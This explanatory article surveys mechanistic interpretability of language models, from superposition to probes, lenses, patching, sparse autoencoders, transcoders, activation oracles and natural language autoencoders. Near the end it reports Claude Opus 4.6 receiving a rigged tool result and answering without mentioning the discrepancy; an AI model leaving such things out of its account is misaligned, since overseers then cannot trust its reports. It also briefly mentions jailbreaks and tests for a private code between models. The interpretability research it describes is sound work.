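# Unknown Mechanisms in Large Language Models and the Limits of the Tools for Inspecting Them

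## What does it mean to say that nobody knows how a language model works?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and running again. Almost all current models are transformers, a type of artificial neural network that does only simple arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The results of that arithmetic depend on the model's weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how developers start with random weights and give the network an enormous amount of text, training it to predict the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. After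 trillions of attempts, the network can summarise a contract or write working software, but the people who trained it cannot explain in detail how it does so.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made this claim to a wide audience in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. But when a model summarises a financial document, Amodei wrote, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it chooses some words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He borrowed a phrase from Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms form during training. OpenAI, a competitor, likewise says in *Understanding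 neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it designs the rules of training and not the resulting behaviours.

The words "specific or precise" carry much of the claim, because at other levels developers know a great deal.

### What developers know exactly

Davies and Khakzar (2024) write in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that researchers have a network's computation graph and all its learned weights, but cannot read off what knowledge those weights encode. To show the known part in full, we can follow the last token, "is", of the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" through a transformer.

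The model first looks up the token in a table that holds one list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The token's embedding becomes the starting value of its residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

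Each layer then makes two additions to the stream. The first comes from attention, which has several "heads" working in parallel. A head at "is" computes a query from the stream at that position and compares it with a key at every position up to and including its own. The comparisons are turned into shares that sum to one. The head uses these shares to average another set of lists, the values, which it has computed from each position. It then multiplies the result by a matrix and adds it to the stream at "is". If a head puts most of its share on "Dallas", it mainly brings over information from there. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, the other part of the layer treats each position separately, so everything one component passes to another goes through the residual stream.

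That other part is the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which typically holds four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. A neuron here is one small calculation. It multiplies the entries of the stream by its own input weights, sums them and passes the total through a simple non-linear function; the plainest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is a single number, and the neuron adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the stream. A whole layer therefore comes to

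new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, repeats this 96 times. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If " Austin" gets the highest probability, the model will probably write it.

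Anyone who has the weights can check every multiplication in this procedure, but no step is labeled "Texas". A person would answer the question by first identifying Texas as the state. The model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin. Checking the arithmetic doesn't show which algorithm the weights implement, and developers mostly cannot determine this.

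Anthropic's researchers have part of the answer in this case. Amodei reports that they traced a path in which a representation of Dallas triggers one of Texas, and Texas together with "capital" then triggers Austin.

### Features, circuits and neurons with several jobs

An explanation of how a language model works needs units larger than single multiplications. It also needs to distinguish weights, which stay fixed once training ends, from activations, the numbers the model computes anew for each prompt. Goodfire, an interpretability company, points out that reading activations does not by itself explain the computation that produced them.

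Researchers usually analyze a model in terms of features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own processing that the model represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image-recognition network and proposed that features correspond to directions, which are particular combinations of neuron activations. They define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In language models, researchers also count attention heads and individual neurons as parts of a circuit.

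OpenAI's 2025 study contains a circuit small enough to describe in full. Its researchers trained a model on Python code, where a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and a double with a double. The circuit works like this:

1. The stream carries single and double quotation marks in separate entries.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block turn these into a signal that some quotation mark is present and a signal for which type it is.
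3. An attention head at the end of the string uses the first signal to find the opening mark, skipping what lies between, and copies its type forward.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The circuit was easier to isolate because they had forced the vast majority of the model's weights to be zero during training. Ordinary models have no such restriction, and each neuron connects to thousands of others.

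Ordinary neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in their vision network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they checked that it was not responding to something the three share. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, make circuits hard to read because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

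### Superposition

The leading explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

Suppose a model has two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. It can represent each feature as an arrow of length one in a plane, and the arrows are spread most evenly when they are 120 degrees apart. The model stores a feature by adding its arrow to a total, and reads it back by measuring how far the total points along that arrow (the dot product). If only A is active, the total is A's arrow, so the model reads 1 for A and a false −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, for both B and C. ReLU then sets the negative readings to zero.

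| Active features | Readings on A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the recovery is perfect. With two, both come back at half strength, and with all three, the arrows cancel and the information is lost. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more will be active together in half of all cases, and the scheme is useless. If each is active one time in a hundred, they overlap in only about 0.03% of cases, so the model can store a third feature with almost no loss of information. Many features of language are rare, since most tokens have nothing to do with, for example, Korean text or Martin Luther King.

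Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn such arrangements. They gave a network five features of varying importance to store in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

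Superposition depends on the non-linear step. For a purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as a penalty for features left out plus a penalty for the square of every overlap. With three equally important features in a triangle, the overlap penalties sum to 1.5, while dropping one feature gives a penalty of 1. Shortening the arrows lowers the triangle's total loss to 1 at best, which ties with dropping a feature. A linear network therefore never gains from superposition. ReLU removes the penalty for negative overlaps when only one feature is active, so superposition can lower the loss. Positive overlaps remain a problem, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies them as the harmful kind. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon overlap positively, and a network has to subtract a small constant from each reading to suppress these overlaps.

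Only a few nearly perpendicular arrows fit in a plane, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A stream with thousands of entries could therefore in principle hold far more features than it has entries. Real transformers seem to need this space, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's entries by about a hundred to one. If transformers do store features this way, some neurons must be polysemantic, since there are not enough neurons to give each feature its own.

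Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. The extent of the problem is now in dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain neurons describe language models as compactly as the features that researchers extract with special tools.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that nobody knows how language models work may be describing one of three problems, each with a different remedy: outsiders have no access to the weights, the available tools are inadequate, or the science is unfinished.

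People who use closed models through a company's servers lack access to the weights, but the developers have it, and anyone can download the weights of open models. Yet Anthropic's own interpretability team writes on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The company's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, from March 2025, likewise describes the strategies that models learn as inscrutable to their developers. Publishing the weights would let more people examine a model, but it would not explain what they found there.

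The complaint about tools is that they can leave even researchers with full access unsure how a model works. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can have strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place and still change the fact by editing somewhere else. When they switch off one component, others sometimes take over its function, which hides what the first one did. Better methods and more computing power might fix such problems. In 2023, after splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, Anthropic judged that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science. In *The Story So Far* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recounts how that confidence faded over the next two years as different teams produced different maps of the same model. Engineering problems alone can't easily explain that kind of disagreement.

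*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that researchers can completely measure, replicate and manipulate a model's internals, but it calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little consensus on a framework. Even the word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and adopted one they admitted was slightly circular, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay of December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI concedes that "full understanding" has no watertight definition either, and adds that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures the field can devise. Gao does not find this discouraging, since AI capabilities advanced quickly without an agreed definition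 of general intelligence.

Very small networks give the clearest evidence that access and size are not the whole difficulty. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection that includes networks trained to find the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, an older and simpler design than the transformer. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand handles three numbers and has 32 weights. The next one they worked on seriously handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It has 432 weights, few enough to fit on one sheet of paper, but they had not explained it. One of its 16 neurons tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and another tracks how much the most recent number raises that maximum. The researchers could interpret five neurons in this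 way, but most of the other eleven have denser connections. By ARC's strict standard, an explanation must allow someone to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random examples. By a looser standard, the network is partly understood.

More pessimistically, some skills may have no compact description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue this in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, where they say that people call something understood when they can describe it compactly. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a comparable set for Go, although networks play it superbly. Much of what a language model has absorbed is miscellaneous fact about the world, and there is no reason to expect that to reduce to a few principles. The argument is stronger against understanding a whole model than against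 understanding one behaviour, as the quotation-mark circuit shows, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a useful intermediate language. Amodei is more hopeful still, and Anthropic's goal of having tools that reliably detect most model problems by 2027 rests on the assumption that effort will overcome the obstacles.

### What understanding could require

How much effort would be enough depends on why people want to understand the model. The least demanding purpose is to give a readable account of the steps behind some behaviour, such as how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

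A more demanding test of understanding is whether researchers can use their knowledge of a model's internals to predict how it will respond to prompts that nobody has tried. The prompts must be untried because anyone can find out how a model responds to a prompt by running it. According to Quanta Magazine, the raw weights and activations are of little help in making such predictions.

Researchers can alter a model's behaviour before they understand the mechanism behind it. Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature influences the output, but it doesn't explain how the model uses the feature when nobody is amplifying it. Ordinary training also routinely changes behaviour without anyone understanding the mechanisms involved. As the case of the stored facts shows, an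 edit can work even in the "wrong" place, so researchers can control a behaviour while describing its mechanism incorrectly.

Ruling out a behaviour is the hardest task, and it is the main concern of Amodei's essay. Amodei argues that because developers cannot see a model's mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. Developers also find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, only by chance or by searching for them. Describing one circuit does not help much, since another part of the model could produce the same behaviour. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that being certain of an answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it overturns that answer, which requires accounting for the entire model in detail.

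It is possible to know how a small enough network works. ARC's smallest example is a network with 10 weights that picks the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers divided all possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network follows one simple formula, and checked them one by one. This showed that the network errs about once in 13,000 cases, and only when the two numbers are nearly equal. The number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth, and ARC does not expect the method to work for much deeper networks.

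## What tools exist for looking inside a model, and how do they work?

ARC could check its ten-weight network region by region, but nobody can do this with a large language model. Researchers use inspection tools, methods that examine a model's weights or activations and not just its outputs. They use each tool to answer a narrower question than how the whole model works. In the sentence about Dallas, for example, one tool can show that the residual stream at "is" contains information about Texas, but researchers need a different tool to show that the model uses this information to reach Austin.

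### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one that detects whether a text concerns Texas, a researcher collects a large number of sentences, labels each one yes or no, runs the model on them and records the residual stream at one layer. The usual probe for a yes-or-no property then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the recorded list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. Training adjusts w and b, and leaves the model itself alone, until p is close to 1 for the "yes" sentences and close to 0 for the rest.

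Suppose the stream had only two entries and training produced w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. For an activation of (2, −1), the dot product w·h is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 1.5, and the formula converts this to a probability of about 0.82 that the text is about Texas.

If the probe is accurate on sentences it was not trained on, the layer contains information about Texas that simple arithmetic can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives several reasons why the model may still not use that information. It may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. And if the probe is itself a network with several layers, it may be computing the property from information that the model never combines.

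Researchers often check a probe by training a second one of the same kind on random labels. These labels have no real connection to the activations, so the second probe's accuracy shows how well a probe can score when there is nothing to find. Researchers subtract it from the first probe's accuracy and call the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on real labels is weak evidence if it also scores 90% on random ones.

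Selectivity still doesn't show use. For that, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In amnesic probing, they remove whatever part of the activation lies along the probe's direction:

new h = h − (w·h / w·w) w.

In the example, w·h and w·w both equal 2.5, so the researcher subtracts w once and gets (0.5, −1.5). The dot product with w is now zero, so the probe gives the same useless answer, 0.27, for every activation treated this way. If the model then becomes worse at naming Austin, the removed information contributed to the answer. If nothing changes, the model may have used a second copy held elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also warn that the removal can leave traces or damage other concepts.

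Probes take little compute to train, but researchers must first think of a property and label examples of it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can therefore use probes to find only concepts they were already looking for.

### Lenses

A lens needs no labels, because it translates activations into the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the model's last step, which turns the final stream into a score (or logit) for every token, and applies it early, to the stream at some intermediate layer ℓ:

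logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)).

Here norm is the rescaling and W_U is the matrix from that last step. The result is a ranked list of the tokens the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers. A researcher can repeat this at every layer to see how the prediction develops.

The method assumes that intermediate layers represent things in the same coordinates as the last one, which is roughly true in late layers but much less so in early ones. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the readouts are unreliable in early layers, and the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens, a later variant, adds a translation for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because of this training, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer even at layers where the model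 is working on an unspoken intermediate step, so a researcher looking for the intermediate step "Texas" might see only the answer "Austin".

Anthropic researchers took a different approach to the translation in 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, rests on measured effects. Imagine nudging one entry of the stream at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The nudge passes through the later layers and changes the final stream, both at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all such effects, with a column for each entry nudged and a row for each entry of the final stream. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them over prompts, over positions t and over all positions t′ from t onward:

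J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged, this is the logit lens. The averaging matters because the table for a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever it is doing with the concept in that prompt. Because later positions count too, the lens picks up words the model may say later, not only the next one.

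In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. They applied the lens in the middle of "crookedly". The readout began with "arithmetic" and "math", then changed to "nine" in later layers and then to "seven". It switched to the token the model was about to write only in the final layers, and none of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

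A readout like this could still be a by-product that the model doesn't use. The researchers tested this using the direction in the stream that the lens assigns to each token. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the answer. When they removed the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction and added an equally large one along "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In similar tests across fourteen categories, the substitute word reached the model's top five candidates 88% of the time.

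The J-lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. If "photo" appears in the readout, nobody can tell from that alone which word it belongs to. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mainly show the upcoming output.

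### Ablation and activation patching

Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" is an example of a causal intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe what happens. The simplest is ablation, which switches off a component by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average value. If the model no longer answers "Austin" when researchers ablate a certain attention head, that head was contributing to the answer. However, a zero may be unlike anything the later layers received during training, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

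Activation patching uses a more natural replacement, a value from the same model's run on another prompt. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the capitals of Italy and France. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on "the capital of Italy is" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "the capital of France is" and note the answer.
3. Run the France prompt again, but at one component, such as a single attention head, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the Italy run. Let the rest of the model continue as normal.

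With some made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Run | Score for "Rome" minus score for "Paris" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Italy prompt | 5 | Rome |
| France prompt | −4 | Paris |
| France prompt with one head's output from the Italy run | 3.2 | Rome |

The scores of the two ordinary runs differ by 9 points, and the patch moves the score by 7.2 points, or 80% of that gap. This head must carry much of the information about which country is in the prompt. Repeating the procedure for every head and MLP block shows where that information travels.

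Patching identifies only the components involved in what differs between the two prompts. The answer to both is a city, so patching cannot reveal which components make the model answer with a city. Finding those would require a contrasting prompt with a different kind of answer, such as "the currency of France is".

In path patching, researchers change a single connection by replacing what one component passes to another, while the rest of the model receives the original value. Like ordinary patching, this requires another run of the model for each test, so testing the enormous number of connections in a large model takes a lot of computation. Attribution patching estimates the effects by multiplying each change in activation by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation. This covers many components at once, but it assumes that a large change acts like a small one scaled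 up, which isn't always true in a non-linear network.

Researchers can assemble a circuit by keeping the components that matter for a task and discarding the others. Programs can automate much of this search, but they don't show what each component does. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers still have to work that out with hypotheses and custom experiments. This is harder because heads, like neurons, tend to do several unrelated things, so a successful patch may transfer a good deal of other information along with the country.

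### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition and give each feature its own number. An SAE is a second network, separate from the language model, that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves:

encoder: f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

decoder: x′ = W_d f + b_d.

The list f holds the strength of every feature and is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one feature, so x′ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises

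loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most features to zero. The researchers choose the number λ to set the balance between the two.

The three arrows from the superposition example show how this works. Their coordinates are A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). In this example, the arrows are both the rows of W_e and the columns of W_d, b_e and b_d are zero, and λ is 0.1.

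| Active in the model | x | f | x′ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The entries of f are the same readings as before, exact for A alone and at half strength when A and B occur together. In the second row, the difference between x and x′ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training with the penalty also tends to make features look weaker than they are. In the first row, for example, lowering the strength of A from 1 to 0.95 would raise the error to 0.0025 but cut the penalty to 0.095, making the total slightly smaller.

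The penalty is necessary because the problem would otherwise have no single answer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes Anthropic's work on a layer of 512 neurons, where infinitely many combinations of the 4,096 features could have produced the same 512 numbers. Requiring most of the features to be zero narrows the choice. The researchers trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. They kept the encoder simple on purpose, since a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the language model itself cannot access.

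Researchers first tried to train models without superposition, to avoid having to undo it afterwards. This didn't produce readable neurons, and a small calculation explains why. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, it identifies the right token a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three equally likely options, for an average loss of about 0.82. If it responds to two, it always leaves two equally likely options, and the loss is 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition.

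SAEs don't need labeled examples, and they can find features that nobody thought to look for. But the features have only numbers, so people or another language model read the passages in which a feature is most active and write a short description of it. The description depends heavily on which texts they read. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings when the examples came from different datasets. A stronger test of a description is to change the feature's value and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, as it did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

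### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE can show that a Texas feature is active, but not how the model computed it. An MLP block sits between one layer's features and the next, and as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain, an SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear step. Tracing the connections through all of them gives circuits too large to read. Their solution was the transcoder. Whereas an SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. It has more units than the block, but only a few are active at a time, and researchers can study these units in place of the neurons.

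Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the MLP blocks together. With x_ℓ for the stream at layer ℓ and y′_ℓ for the imitation of that layer's MLP output, the formulas are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

y′_ℓ = sum over all layers k up to ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ a_k.

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, which makes the circuits much simpler. The training loss is again squared error plus a sparsity penalty.

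From this, the researchers build an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output on one prompt:

1. They substitute the transcoder's features for the MLP neurons, which gives a "replacement model".
2. For the prompt in question, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, in the form of "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each other token, at their values in the original model. The replacement now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
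3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, the links between features are linear, so a feature's total input is a plain sum. If a Dallas feature has strength 4 and the weight between it and a Texas feature is 0.5, it contributes 2.
4. They prune the graph. With the usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and costs about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. They then group similar features by hand.

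Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital. This group and the Texas features both feed a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

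All of this describes the replacement model, and the real model could reach the same answer differently, so the researchers intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital stayed largely the same, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals. They then found the features for California by analysing the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features in the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

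That last result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. A later step evidently takes the state as its input and finds the capital. We learn less from the test about what else the model does. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information moves between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it. The relative strength of the two routes is also uncertain, because *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found in a toy model that these transcoders can represent a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. In the Dallas case, this error would make the shortcut look stronger than it is, but it would not produce a false Texas step.

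Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Once one exists for an open model, outside researchers can use public software such as *circuit-tracer* to produce graphs and repeat these interventions.

### Models that describe activations in words

A list of tokens or a graph of several hundred nodes still takes an expert to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for building tools that translate activations directly into sentences. These tools use a language model to do the translation.

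The earliest versions required no training. In Patchscopes, a method from 2024, researchers take an activation from one prompt and patch it into another designed to make the model put the activation's content into words. Barez and colleagues reproduce an example in which the second prompt reads "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with the one they want to read. The model continues the pattern of repetition, so it tends to write what the activation represents. But patching an activation into an unfamiliar place can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, which may distort the answer.

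LatentQA trains one model to answer questions about another model's activations. To make a training example, researchers give the model being studied a prompt, such as an instruction to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and record an activation. They pair the activation with a question about how the assistant will respond and an answer that describes the self-assured tone. After training on many such examples, the trained model can answer questions about activations without seeing the prompts that produced them.

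In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training to include classification tasks, questions about hidden instructions, and predicting the text before or after an activation. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains an ordinary question and a row of placeholder tokens, where the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own. For the Dallas sentence, a researcher could feed in the activations at "is" and ask which state they represent.

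If the oracle answers "Texas", it may have read a representation of Texas. Or it may have reconstructed the words "state containing Dallas" from the activations and worked out the answer itself, in which case the answer is not evidence of how the original model reasoned. Researchers call this text inversion, and Barez and colleagues describe such shortcuts as severe and widespread in existing tools. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also lists hallucinated and vague answers among the main problems. Its improved training method made the oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in an activation, so an omission doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation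 Oracles* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, which is to sample several answers to the same question and keep an answer only if enough samples agree on it.

All these question-answering tools need training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, largely remove this requirement by using two models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average of

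‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it represents each activation as a few paragraphs of English instead of a list of feature strengths. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. The researchers first train the pair on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

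The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Training on summaries and a penalty on changes in the verbalizer's output keep the text in recognisable English. To check whether the two models had still developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which suggests that the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

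To test for a causal effect, the researchers used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's stream at the line break. When this change was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but the description had evidently captured something that influenced the rhyme.

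Individual statements in these descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included the name of a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can check, because there are no known correct answers for claims about what the model believes or intends.

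The researchers therefore use the descriptions mainly to generate hypotheses, which they test with other tools. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum whose answer was 491, using a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the tool's result when it wrote its answer.

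The tools differ a good deal in what they require and in which part of the model they cover:

| Tool | Labels | Extra training | Use of the model's weights | Part of the model covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes, for each property | A small classifier | Only to record activations | Activations at a chosen layer, for one property |
| Logit lens | None | None | The final rescaling and matrix | The stream at any layer, as single tokens; poor in early layers |
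| J-lens | None | None, but an average over about 1,000 prompts | All layers after the one studied | The stream in the middle layers, as single tokens |
| Ablation and patching | None, but patching needs contrasting prompts | None | To run the model with altered activations | Any component or connection |
| Sparse autoencoder | None, but features need naming afterwards | A large second network | Only to record activations | Activations at one point in the model |
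| Transcoder and attribution graph | None, but features need naming afterwards | A large stand-in for the MLP blocks | All | The steps between features on one prompt, with attention patterns fixed |
| LatentQA and activation oracles | Questions with known answers | A fine-tuned language model | To record activations and, for an oracle, to fine-tune a copy | Activations at chosen layers and tokens |
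| Natural language autoencoder | Text summaries at the start only | Two fine-tuned copies of the model | To record activations and make both copies | The stream at one layer, one token at a time |

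## How much of a model's computation do the tools leave unexplained?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders approximate part of a model, so researchers can measure what is missing by comparing the approximation with the original. The several ways of measuring this give very different answers.

### Variance in the activations

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. With x for an activation, x′ for the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ for the average activation, it is

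FVU = (average of ‖x − x′‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²).

A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the average activation has an FVU of 1. Suppose the three-arrow SAE from the earlier example processes four tokens. Only feature A is active on the first, only B on the second, only C on the third, and both A and B on the fourth. The SAE's squared error is 0 on the first three tokens and 0.25 on the fourth, so the average is 0.0625. The average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 0.9375, so the FVU is about 0.067, and the SAE "explains" 93% of the variance. But all of the error is on the fourth token, where the SAE gets both features wrong.

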